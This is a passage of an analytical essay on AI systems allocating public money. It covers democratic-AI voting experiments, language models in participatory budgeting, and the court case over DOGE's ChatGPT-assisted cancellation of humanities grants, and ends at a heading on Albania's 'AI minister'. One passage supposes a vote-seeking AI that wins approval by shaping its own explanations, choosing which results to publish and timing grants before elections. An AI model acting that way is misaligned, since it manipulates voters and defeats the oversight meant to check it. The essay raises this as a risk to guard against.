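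The second route starts small, with state enterprises, companies that sovereign wealth funds control, public procurement or communities that volunteer. An elected body could compare the trial's results with those elsewhere and end it if the results were poor. The main practical problem is trade with outsiders. If a bag of fertiliser costs 52 euros inside the scheme and 40 outside, farmers will buy it outside, so the scheme needs a charge at its border. Volunteers may also be more honest and patient than the general population, in which case the scheme would work less well when extended to everyone than it did in the trial.

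On the third route, private companies extend their own planning systems until a few companies control much of the economy, and a government then takes over the systems for public use. This route fits existing trends best but gives elected bodies the least control during the transition. Those bodies would act only after the companies had the data, the staff and great political influence, and Parson expected the takeover to be a revolutionary change with a risk of violence. The software might also not suit public use, since a company can sell to people without measuring pollution or their welfare. Parson therefore urged governments to invest early in AI for public purposes, and suggested that this might be the most radical idea in his paper.

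In *Beyond capitalism*, Benanav (2026) proposes introducing his investment boards gradually, through a series of major reforms that each shift the balance of power and make the next one possible. Like Parson's second route, this avoids changing everything at once, but it builds the democratic institutions first. That order helps accountability, because an elected board with experience of choosing investments would be better able to judge an AI's advice. But it also takes longer, and a later government could stop the reforms halfway.

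Parson's narrower version, Capital Max, would also concentrate on investment. It would allocate capital to firms or adjust what they pay for it, while people and firms would still set all other prices. Index funds and trading programs already automate part of this work. Capital Max could compete with private investors, so a firm it rejected could look for money elsewhere, and a parliament that closed it would still have a working capital market. But it would need the same objective function as the full system, and the discount rate matters more for investment than for almost anything else. At 1%, Capital Max would pay 40 million euros today for a flood barrier that prevents 100 million euros of damage in fifty years. At 4%, it would not. Private investors would rarely pay for such a barrier at either rate because they could not collect the benefit, so the money would have to come from a public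 budget that parliament votes on.

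## Experiments in which people vote on how an AI divides money

Parson's plan would let voters or their representatives set four numbers and leave the rest to a machine. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried a more direct method, in which an AI designed a complete rule for sharing money and people voted on it. The researchers, mainly from the AI company DeepMind, trained a small neural network to find the rule that would win the most votes. The network could only divide a fund among four players.

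### The investment game

Four strangers play online. In each round, one of them receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the game. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a referee divides it among the players. After ten rounds under one referee and ten under another, the players vote on which one they want for four final rounds, which also earn them money.

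The AI's rule competed with three standard ones. The "strict egalitarian" rule splits the fund equally. The "libertarian" rule pays each player 1.6 times what they put in. The "liberal egalitarian" rule bases each player's payout on the fraction of their own coins they put in, so someone who gives 4 of 4 coins receives more than someone who gives 6 of 10.

In an example round from the paper's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), one player puts 6 coins into the fund and another puts in 4, so the fund grows from 10 coins to 16. The table shows how many coins each player would have at the end of the round if the first player started with 10 and the other three with 4 each.

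| Player | Start | Put in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich player | 10 | 6 | 8 | 13.6 | 10 |
| Poor player who gives everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Each of the other two | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Under the equal split, the two players who gave nothing finish with twice as much as the one who gave everything. In the experiments, contributions under this rule fell from round to round. The libertarian rule encouraged people to invest but left large inequalities. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poor players learned to give more, but the rich player did not, and gave less when the others were poorer. In the most unequal game, the rich player received 10 of the 16 coins, so giving less made the fund much smaller.

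### Training an AI to win votes

Training the AI on live players would have been slow and expensive. The researchers therefore used about 4,000 records from pilot games to train neural networks that imitated human players, and they gave these simulated players a formula for voting. In the pilots, people's votes had depended mostly on their payouts from the fund relative to the coins they started with. If r is a player's payout divided by their starting coins, added up over ten rounds, the simulated player chose rule A over rule B with probability

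1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(r_A − r_B)))

A player whose r was higher by 1 under rule A would vote for it about 80% of the time. Over 10,000 training steps, the AI adjusted its rule to win as many of these votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule. That rule had won a simulated tournament among the standard rules and mixtures of them, which produced no majority cycles.

The rule the AI learned resembles the liberal egalitarian one but pays almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. If a third player in the example had put in 1 coin out of 4, the liberal egalitarian rule would have paid that player 2.4 coins, and the AI's rule almost nothing. The voting formula is probably part of the reason the rule favors poor players. An extra coin adds 0.5 to r for someone who starts with 2 coins but only 0.1 for someone who starts with 10, so the AI needed fewer coins to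 win the votes of the three poor players.

The researchers then tested the rule on new people. Altogether 4,776 took part in the first three experiments.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |

The AI's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule came from the more equal games. In the most unequal game, the AI's rule lost by 162 votes to 210, according to the preprint. When the researchers combined the two most unequal games, they found no reliable difference between the two rules.

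The researchers also tested the AI against human referees. They gave 61 former players up to an hour of training for the role and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of the new players who tried both, 62.4% preferred the AI. The human referees responded less to what players contributed than the AI did, and paid poor players too little for giving most of what they had. But they had practised on only three full games, compared with about five million simulated games for the AI.

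### Approval without oversight

The players chose between two finished rules that the researchers had selected. They could not amend either rule, ask for reasons or change their minds during the final rounds, so the vote measured approval and gave them very little control. Koster and colleagues present the researchers' selection of the rules as a way for people to keep control. It is a form of agenda power, which protects voters only if whoever holds it is accountable to them.

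The conditions were also unusually good for voting. A game lasted less than half an hour and paid at most £8. The players had played under both rules for ten rounds and seen everyone's payouts, while voters in an election rarely get to try two tax systems before choosing one. Nobody had a reason to vote tactically, because a rule with three of the four votes had a 75% chance of being used in the final rounds. The players did not know which referee was a machine, and Koster and colleagues accept that some might have preferred a human if they had known.

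Winning votes may also mean serving the majority at everyone else's expense. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that it is less acute in their game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the rich, as they do in real economies. They add that designers could write protections for minorities into the AI's objective, much as laws protect minorities today. One of their experiments suggests that a majority will hold back without such protections when it needs the minority's money. They trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and it learned to pay the poor players and neglect the rich one. When real people played under its rule, the rich players stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poor players lost money too. In a vote between the two AI-designed rules, 57.2% of 736 players preferred the original. People who are too ill to work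 have nothing comparable to withhold, so a majority would not have the same reason to protect them.

An AI that tries to win votes might also learn to please voters without serving them. In this game it could win votes only through the payouts, but a more capable system could win them more easily by writing its own explanations, choosing which results to publish or timing its grants for the weeks before an election. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave their system no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not keep a record of individual players, and the researchers could draw its whole rule on a chart. An AI that managed a real fund would need records of past grants, so it would lose that safeguard.

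Koster and colleagues say that their results do not support "AI government". They see the method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to adopt or reject. A parliament could, for example, use it to test a draft rule for insulation grants on volunteers before voting on the rule.

### A shared pool that can run out

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave a more capable network a harder task. Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round the AI offers them units from the pool, and each player keeps some and returns the rest. The returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200 and never recovers once it is empty. If everyone keeps 29% of each offer, the pool lasts indefinitely. A player who keeps more can gain at the others' expense, but if all the players do so, the pool shrinks.

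This time the researchers trained the AI to maximise the players' total earnings, without using votes. In the first experiment, 160 groups played for 40 rounds. When the manager offered everyone equal amounts, only 5% of games reached the end with all four players still active. When it offered each player an amount proportional to what they had last returned, 60% of games reached the end, but never with all four players, because anyone who once returned nothing received nothing from then on. Under the AI, 65% reached the end, and in more than half of those all four players were still active. When a player returned nothing, the AI typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was full.

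The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, where

w = (R / 200)^22

and R is the current size of the pool. With a full pool the rule offers everyone the same. At 180 units it divides only about 10% equally, so almost everything goes to the players who return the most. In a second experiment this rule earned the players about as much as the AI did. In a third, a retrained AI earned them more, but they rated the handwritten rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. The comparison favoured the handwritten rule, because the researchers had explained to players how it worked but had told them only what the AI was aiming for.

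A legislature could control the handwritten rule far more easily than the network. It could pass the formula as law, change the exponent by an ordinary vote and have clerks apply it, so the rule would still work if the AI were switched off. If the retrained AI's extra earnings also appeared in real use, choosing the rule would mean giving them up, and voters could decide whether the added control was worth it.

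### Turning residents' votes into a budget

Both games had four players and one kind of good. In *participatory budgeting*, which many cities use, residents vote on public projects such as parks and clinics, and a rule turns their votes into a list the city can afford. Formally, each project p has a cost c(p), the city has a budget b, and each of n voters approves some of the projects. The rule must choose a set of projects W whose total cost c(W) satisfies

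c(W) ≤ b

Many sets of projects usually meet this condition, so the city also needs to measure how satisfied voters would be with each set. A common measure counts the funded projects that each voter approved. Another adds up the cost of those projects, on the assumption that expensive projects are worth more to the people who want them.

Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, print a small example with ten voters and a budget of 2,500.

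| Project | Cost | Voters who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 4 |
| B | 800 | 4 |
| C | 1,400 | 7 |
| D | 1,000 | 5 |
| E | 1,200 | 3 |

If the city counts projects, the best set is A, B and D, with 13 approvals in total, but if it counts money, the best set is C and D. Both sets cost 2,400. Whether the most popular project is funded therefore depends on a formula that does not appear on the ballot.

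Damle and Faltings tested whether language models could choose which projects to fund. They used 24 cases from an online experiment, each with about 75 voters, 10 or 20 projects and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The three models, two versions of Llama 3.1 and one of Qwen2.5, are open-weight and far weaker than today's best. The models received the votes as data in one version of the task and as ordinary sentences in another. In a third, they received only each voter's age, sex and education, and had to guess what people wanted. Damle and Faltings compared the total satisfaction from each model's choices with that from a standard algorithm, which funds the projects with the most satisfaction per dollar first.

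| What the model received | Satisfaction relative to the algorithm | Answers in the right format and within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Votes as data | 0.67 | 80% |
| Votes as sentences | 0.70 | 75% |
| No votes | 0.68 | 72% |

Damle and Faltings conclude that language models show promise where people cannot easily express their preferences as numbers. But the result without votes may mean only that the models made poor use of the votes when they had them. The best result with votes as data, from Qwen2.5, was 0.90, and the best without votes was 0.82. The models were also weak at guessing what people wanted. In one set of runs, between 31% and 47% of the projects they picked as the most popular quarter were on the true list, compared with an average of 25% for random picks.

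Even a perfect guess would be a poor substitute for a vote. Residents who had changed their minds, or who disagreed with most people of their age and education, could not tell the city so or punish it for last year's choices.

Some answers contradicted themselves. One Llama model submitted five projects costing about $816,000 in total, although its explanation described cutting the list to three because all five would exceed the $500,000 limit. In another case, the same model spent only $137,000, while the standard algorithm would have spent $481,400. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and a few lines of software can reject any list that exceeds the budget. But a city that relied on the explanation for the over-budget list would have believed it was funding three projects.

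### Asking a model to write the rule

A city can ask a model to write a rule for choosing projects, instead of asking it to choose them, and then apply the rule with ordinary software. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, tried this with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model wrote rules as short computer programs, which the researchers scored on real ballots. It then combined and modified the better ones over many rounds. The researchers used 617 cases from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, developing the rules on small cases and testing them mostly on larger ones.

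A rule's score was the satisfaction it produced as a share of the maximum possible, minus 1 whenever its fairness fell below a threshold. Under the fairness standard, if a group of voters all approve the same projects and their share of the budget would pay for those projects, every member should be at least as satisfied as the projects would make them.

In the example above, each voter's share of the budget is 250. The seven supporters of C together have 1,750, enough for a project that costs 1,400, and the supporters of A, B and D can also afford theirs. But one voter approves only C, another only D, and a third only A and E. Funding both C and D leaves 100, too little for A or E, so no affordable list meets the standard. Thach and colleagues therefore measure how close a list comes to meeting it. For each group, they calculate the fraction of the deserved satisfaction that the worst-off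 member receives, capped at 1, and then average across the groups. The list A, B and D leaves a supporter of C with nothing, and the list C and D leaves a supporter of A with nothing, so both score 0.75.

One of the rules the model wrote gives each project the priority

√a / (1 + c/b)

where a is the fraction of voters who approve it, c is its cost and b is the budget. The city funds projects in order of priority and skips any it can no longer afford. The square root helps projects with few supporters, because four times as many approvals only doubles the priority. In the example, the rule funds C and then A, leaving 500 that is too little for anything else.

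The table gives results for the larger cases when satisfaction counts money.

| Rule | Satisfaction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible total satisfaction | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Most approved projects first | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Rules written by the model | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Cities most often use the second rule. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support, and the version in the table then spends what is left over. The model's rules produce slightly more satisfaction and slightly less fairness than this version, so a council could reasonably choose either. When satisfaction is measured by counting projects, the model's rules have almost no advantage. They score 0.99 for satisfaction and 0.94 for fairness, while funding the projects with the most approvals per unit of cost first scores 0.98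 and 0.97.

A stronger model might well find better rules, but researchers have proved that increasing fairness can reduce total satisfaction, so someone will still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. In this study, the researchers made that choice when they set the fairness threshold. A city council could set it instead and publish the finished rule so that any resident could recalculate the result. That would give voters more control than letting a model pick projects directly. But the tests reused old ballots, so they cannot show whether residents would accept the new rules or vote differently once they knew how the rules worked.

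### Tests for collective control

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, borrow tests from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. They treat an AI system as a function

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is the task, each P is what one affected person or group has said it wants, and Y is the result. Treating everyone equally is too weak a test, because a system that ignores everyone would pass it.

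A better test is whether anyone ends up worse off for having stated a preference. An auditor could check the insulation fund by running the system with and without the tenants' association's submission. If the association would prefer the result without it, the system has failed in that case. The auditor can repeat the test on thousands of cases and report the failure rate. Ministers can't be tested this way, because they can't forget one letter and decide again. Another check compares the system's normal result with its result when it ignores all submissions. If everyone prefers the second result, collecting their views has done harm.

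Bachmann and colleagues also consider fairness over time. If the same 60% of residents win ten yearly decisions in a row, the other 40% have had no influence, even though each vote was fair when considered alone. A proportional system would let the smaller group decide about four of the ten. Koster's players voted only once, so the experiment could not test for this problem.

People could also vote on whether to use a system at all, and on what conditions. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the people affected first vote for a short list of measures, such as the rate of wrongly refused applications, and then set a limit for each by taking the median of their proposals. If five groups proposed limits of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20% on wrongful refusals, the limit would be 3%, and the last group couldn't raise it by proposing 50% instead. Bachmann and colleagues would require a new decision for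 each new use, because companies often sell the same system for many purposes. Choosing the measures and limits together with a guarantee of fairness is still an open problem.

This gives the public a say before a system goes into use, which the players in the investment game did not have. But Bachmann and colleagues leave the company that builds the system out of the vote because it has the final say over what the system does. They also do not cover monitoring once the system is in use. A 3% limit on wrongful refusals would therefore bind a supplier only if a law or contract enforced it and someone kept counting the refusals after every update.

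## The American humanities grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

In April 2025, staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump had created by executive order in January, cancelled grants to more than 1,400 scholars, museums, universities and other recipients in the United States. The grants, worth over $100 million, came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports books, archives, exhibitions and teaching. Nobody told the recipients that a chatbot had helped choose which grants to cancel. Bachmann and colleagues, by contrast, would let the people affected by an AI system vote on it before anyone uses it.

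The fullest account of the case is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* by Colleen McMahon (2026), the federal judge who decided it. She drew on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The chatbot was the early 2025 version of ChatGPT, a general-purpose system far weaker than those of late 2026. It sorted short texts and had no power to cancel grants.

### What Congress had laid down

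Congress founded NEH in 1965 and pays for its grants. The law gives the power to award them to a chairperson, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. NEH's staff and panels of outside experts assess each proposal before it goes to a council of the chairperson and 26 private citizens. The chairperson must wait for the council's recommendation before deciding, unless the grant is small or the council takes too long. Chairs have followed the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time.

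The statute also directs NEH to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities, and to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. For grants already awarded, Congress provided for reports from grantees and for consequences if they fail to do the funded work. Adam Wolfson, an official with about two decades at NEH, could recall only a couple of grant terminations, and the examples he gave involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

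### How DOGE chose the grants

On his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a loose term for efforts to include groups that have faced exclusion. NEH's staff rated the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021, when Joe Biden became president, with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

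On 12 March 2025 two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged a humanities project before. Allies of Elon Musk had recruited them from the technology industry, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million still unspent.

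Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH's staff had rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No". Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

The words "at all" made a yes likely, since almost any humanities project has some connection with culture or identity. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, recordings of Boston Pops concerts and an edition of ancient Roman laws. It also labelled a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes as DEI, without giving a reason and in more than the 120 characters allowed. McMahon suspected that the repeated requests had led ChatGPT to supply the grounds for cancelling grants that Fox wanted. Nobody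 tested this. Fox could have done so by comparing a sample of the answers with the full applications, but he and Cavanaugh never opened the applications. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each grant's description and size, and whether any money remained.

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an intermediary step, but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name a grant that he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's "yes".

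When McDonald received the lists, he did not know that a chatbot had written many of the reasons on them. On 31 March Fox emailed him that there was pressure "from the top" to finish. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic. The next day McDonald asked DOGE to spare the projects whose stated reason showed no DEI element, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

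DOGE then sent the termination letters from an address outside NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. In one version, DOGE told grantees that NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda", without mentioning DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, most of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

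### The ruling of 7 May 2026

Three associations of scholars sued on 1 May 2025. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued eleven days later, along with several grantees acting on behalf of everyone in their position. A year later, Judge McMahon declared the terminations unlawful.

McMahon held that DOGE had no authority to end the grants. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was purely advisory and that Congress had not created it. McMahon reasoned that such a body cannot cancel funding that Congress has put under someone else's control, and that a president cannot grant by executive order a power that Congress withheld. Trump's own orders left the decisions to agency heads. The government replied that McDonald had made the final decision, but McMahon called his signature a "fig leaf". McDonald testified that the decision was his, but he could not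 explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others.

McMahon also found that the terminations violated freedom of speech. A government may choose its own message, and Congress may decline to fund an activity, as it did when it barred the use of family-planning money for abortion. But NEH pays private people to express their own ideas, and officials may not withdraw that support because they dislike the ideas. McMahon treated DEI as a viewpoint, although that description fits many of these grants poorly. A recording of a Boston Pops concert, for example, expresses no opinion about inclusion. She held that the label's accuracy did not matter, because DOGE had cancelled the grants for views it believed they expressed. DOGE had also singled out grants for their association with the Biden administration, which the Constitution also forbids.

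Finally, she found a breach of equal protection, the rule that government may not treat people differently by race, ethnicity or religion without a compelling reason. ChatGPT answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and no for a West Texas programme for veterans to discuss books about war. Fox testified that a film about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the Civil War, counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

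The government defended the cancellations on democratic grounds, arguing that it was running federal programmes according to the goals of an elected branch of government. McMahon accepted that a new administration may prefer different projects, within the limits of the statute. But voters elect Congress too, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to decide how to spend public money. Congress had told NEH to favour some of the subjects that DOGE counted against a grant. A president who disagrees can ask Congress to change the statute or appropriate less money.

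### Whose decision the chatbot's answers were

The government suggested that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument, holding that the government makes an AI's classifications its own when it adopts them in an official act. She compared the argument to a lawyer filing a brief full of invented cases and blaming the chatbot that invented them. She called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and set the criterion, and Fox had copied the answers word for word into his lists.

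Therefore, neither Fox's ignorance of what ChatGPT meant by DEI nor his admission that he had done nothing to stop it from discriminating by race protected the government. Under the opposite rule, officials would have benefited from knowing as little as possible about the systems they use. McMahon's rule removes one of the "ethics sinks" that Schmitz and Bryson warn about.

The ruling has limits. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities, so the order binds the government but does not punish either man. The ruling also comes from a trial court, and other judges are free to disagree with it. McMahon was describing classifications that officials had copied into their own documents. If an AI agent cancelled grants and sent the letters itself, no official would separately adopt its answer. Her reasoning would probably still apply, because somebody would have chosen the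 agent and given it the task. But a court would first have to determine which office had done so, and whether that office had the power to cancel grants.

### Who held each part of control

The table compares the legal arrangement with what happened.

| Part of control | By law | In spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the ends | Congress | Fox and Cavanaugh, citing the president's orders |
| Seeing how the selection worked | NEH's chairman and staff | Fox and Cavanaugh |
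| Changing the list | NEH's chairman | Fox and Cavanaugh |
| Stopping it | NEH's chairman, or a court | Nobody at NEH; a court intervened in July |

The aims of the cancellations kept changing. Wolfson understood at first that DOGE was looking for DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear that they would also cancel grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. In testimony quoted in ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), Cavanaugh gave a third aim, cutting the federal deficit from $2 trillion to nearly zero. DOGE announced savings of $163 million from these grants, less than 0.01% of that deficit. With so many aims, no overseer could have told whether a particular cancellation was a mistake.

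McDonald's role is harder to judge. McMahon described him as powerless, and Fox did tell him by email that the terminations would go ahead that week. But he held the legal authority, and he let DOGE use his name. If he had refused, DOGE would have had to send the letters under its own name or find another chairman, and grantees would have learned much sooner who was making the decisions. Congress had required the council's advice for awarding grants, but the council's members had no part in ending them.

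Fire-alarm oversight could work in this case because the grantees had every reason to complain. But they did not know how their grants had been chosen for cancellation, and the government was slow to tell the court. It first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which explained how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must disclose evidence and answer questions under oath. Fox and Cavanaugh testified in January 2026. On 6 March, eleven months after the cancellation letters went out, the plaintiffs filed the evidence with their request for judgment, according to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026).

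The missing evidence had already affected the case. In July 2025, McMahon knew nothing of the ChatGPT method and little about DOGE's role. She thought the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech but had not shown that they would win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. Ten months later, she gave DOGE's lack of authority as the first ground for her decision.

The evidence could easily have been lost. The officials had also used Signal, a messaging app, and the app had automatically deleted some of their messages. The prompt and the answers survived because Fox kept them in a spreadsheet. An agency that uses a more capable system could automatically record every instruction, source and answer, but only if somebody requires it to and forbids the staff to erase the record.

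### What the court could repair

McMahon's interim order of July 2025 stopped the government from spending the grant money on anything else, but it did not get the money to the grantees. The American Council of Learned Societies' *ACLS, AHA, and MLA Commend Court Decision Granting Preliminary Injunction* welcomed the order, although the judge had granted it in the Authors Guild's suit and denied the associations' own request. The associations appealed the denial.

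The final order requires the government to withdraw the termination letters and inform every affected grantee. It also forbids the government from ending the same grants again on similar grounds, but it does not require immediate payment. A federal law, the Tucker Act, sends most contract claims of more than $10,000 against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has no general power to order officials to reverse a decision. If NEH still does not pay, a grantee may therefore need to file a second lawsuit there.

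The ruling came too late for some projects. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had won a $60,000 grant to write a book about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in antiquities. According to her complaint, NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job. Her grant was to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and McMahon ruled a week after that period ended.

On the day of the ruling it was unclear whether the government would appeal, the Associated Press reported. The part of the ruling most vulnerable on appeal is McMahon's view that her court could hear the case. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued emergency orders in two other disputes over cancelled grants. One suspended an order requiring the government to pay, and the other suspended a decision that had set grant terminations aside. In the second case, Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought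 such challenges probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

McMahon said those disputes were different because they arose under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, while she relied on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority. If a higher court rejected that distinction, it could overturn her order without deciding anything about ChatGPT.

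### What the chatbot contributed

ChatGPT made the work fast. The termination letters went out about three weeks after DOGE first met with NEH. If Fox and Cavanaugh had instead split 1,400 applications between them and spent an hour reading each one, they would have needed more than four months of full-time work.

Fox had already run a keyword search, which is just as quick as using ChatGPT but shows only that a word occurs. ChatGPT wrote a sentence about each project, so the lists looked as though someone had considered every grant. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of these sentences, he agreed that they made no sense. He could not have examined them all in the days before the terminations. DOGE had marked 1,057 grants as DEI, and checking them at two minutes each would have taken him 35 hours. In Jo's model, a boss can overrule a subordinate only with effort. McDonald faced the same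 problem, with a subordinate that could write reasons far faster than he could read them.

Officials did the rest without AI. The pressure came from the White House, and officials overruled the chairman and typed his signature. Cavanaugh had sent his list of Biden-era grants before the ChatGPT results reached NEH. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, roughly 400 of which had no DEI label. Because DOGE spared so few grants, a more accurate chatbot might have corrected hundreds of labels and still saved hardly any projects. The case is therefore weak evidence about the danger of letting an AI allocate money, but better evidence of how officials can use one to make a largely settled decision look like a review.

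### A capable system with a lawful mandate

A more capable AI system would not have fixed DOGE's method. Even if the system had identified DEI perfectly, DOGE would still have had no authority over the grants, and the system would have picked out disfavoured views more reliably.

Suppose NEH's chairman asks a highly capable AI to read every application, expert review and progress report, and to find grantees who are not doing what they promised. The AI cites the evidence in each case, the grantee can reply, and the chairman decides. None of McMahon's objections would apply. Her order leaves NEH free to act on lawful grounds specific to the individual grant, and it does not forbid using AI.

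Discrimination by such a system would be harder to prove than it was in 2026. McMahon could point to explicit classifications because the reasons listed in Fox's spreadsheets named Black, Jewish and female subjects. A more capable system might score projects for "scholarly significance", explain each score in neutral language and still mark down Black history more often than military history. As McMahon sets out the law, plaintiffs who challenge a neutral rule for its unequal effects must also show a discriminatory purpose. It is unclear what would count as a discriminatory purpose if no official intended the result and the pattern came from the system's training.

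Testing could supply some of the missing evidence. An auditor could take the proposal about Chinese American veterans, change only the group it concerns, and check whether the score changes. A consistent difference across thousands of such pairs would reveal bias even if every explanation sounded reasonable. It would not by itself prove that anyone intended to discriminate, but officials who saw the result and kept using the system would find it harder to deny intent.

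The plaintiffs' claim under the Administrative Procedure Act bears more directly on the quality of an AI's reasoning. The Act requires an agency to examine the relevant facts and give a satisfactory explanation for what it does. A one-line answer based on a short description would probably fail that test, but a careful assessment of the whole file might pass. McMahon did not decide the claim, because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds and the Supreme Court's emergency orders made it doubtful that she could hear it. How good an AI's reasons must be before an agency may rely on them therefore remains unsettled.

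## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

On 11 September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new cabinet that included a chatbot as "virtual minister". It is called Diella, the feminine form of the Albanian word for sun. The government gave it a face and a speech in parliament, whereas DOGE's staff kept quiet about their chatbot. AP reported that Rama promised Diella would help make public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts, "100% free of corruption". Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU treats public-sector corruption as one of the main obstacles.

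### What the decree did

The president's decrees appointing the government did not make Diella a minister or give it any legal powers. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Diella is not among the 16 members of the cabinet. The constitution requires each member to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and answer for the result. The decrees instead give Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister".

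A week later parliament met to debate the new government's programme. Rama played a video of the avatar during his speaking time, because the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Opposition members, who disputed the result of the May election, shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition had debated an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or programme. Members did not learn how the system would judge a bid or who would check it.

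### A chatbot that has not handled a tender

Diella began work on 19 January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents from the portal carried its digital seal, according to a government description reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption* reports that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, and on other Microsoft models. The assistant answers questions about certificates and permits, and chatbots of its generation are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

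As far as the public record shows, Diella has never evaluated or awarded a tender. In February, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) found that it was still a virtual assistant working within fixed limits. According to Tirfax News, Rama said in 2025 that AI would handle 95% of the procurement process and that the system would be fully operational by the end of 2026. By July 2026, the government instead expected a first test in 2027 and possible use from 2028, according to Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026).

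Lara Jakes of the New York Times cites a December 2025 analysis in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations said that the AI minister had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That claim is hard to reconcile with a tender system that had not yet reached its first test. Jakes also says that nobody can measure how far Diella has reduced corruption (*Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a translation of the Times report).

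The government says outsiders will be able to audit the system's work on tenders, but it has not said which outsiders or what they would see. In October 2025 DW noted that the government had given no details of the training data, the code or the human supervision. Ten months later the government still had not explained how the system would obtain and assess information about bids. At least two layers of the system would matter to an auditor. Microsoft and OpenAI control the underlying models and can update or withdraw them, and AKSHI writes the instructions and connects the data. Parliament has no publicly documented access to either layer.

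### The investigation of AKSHI

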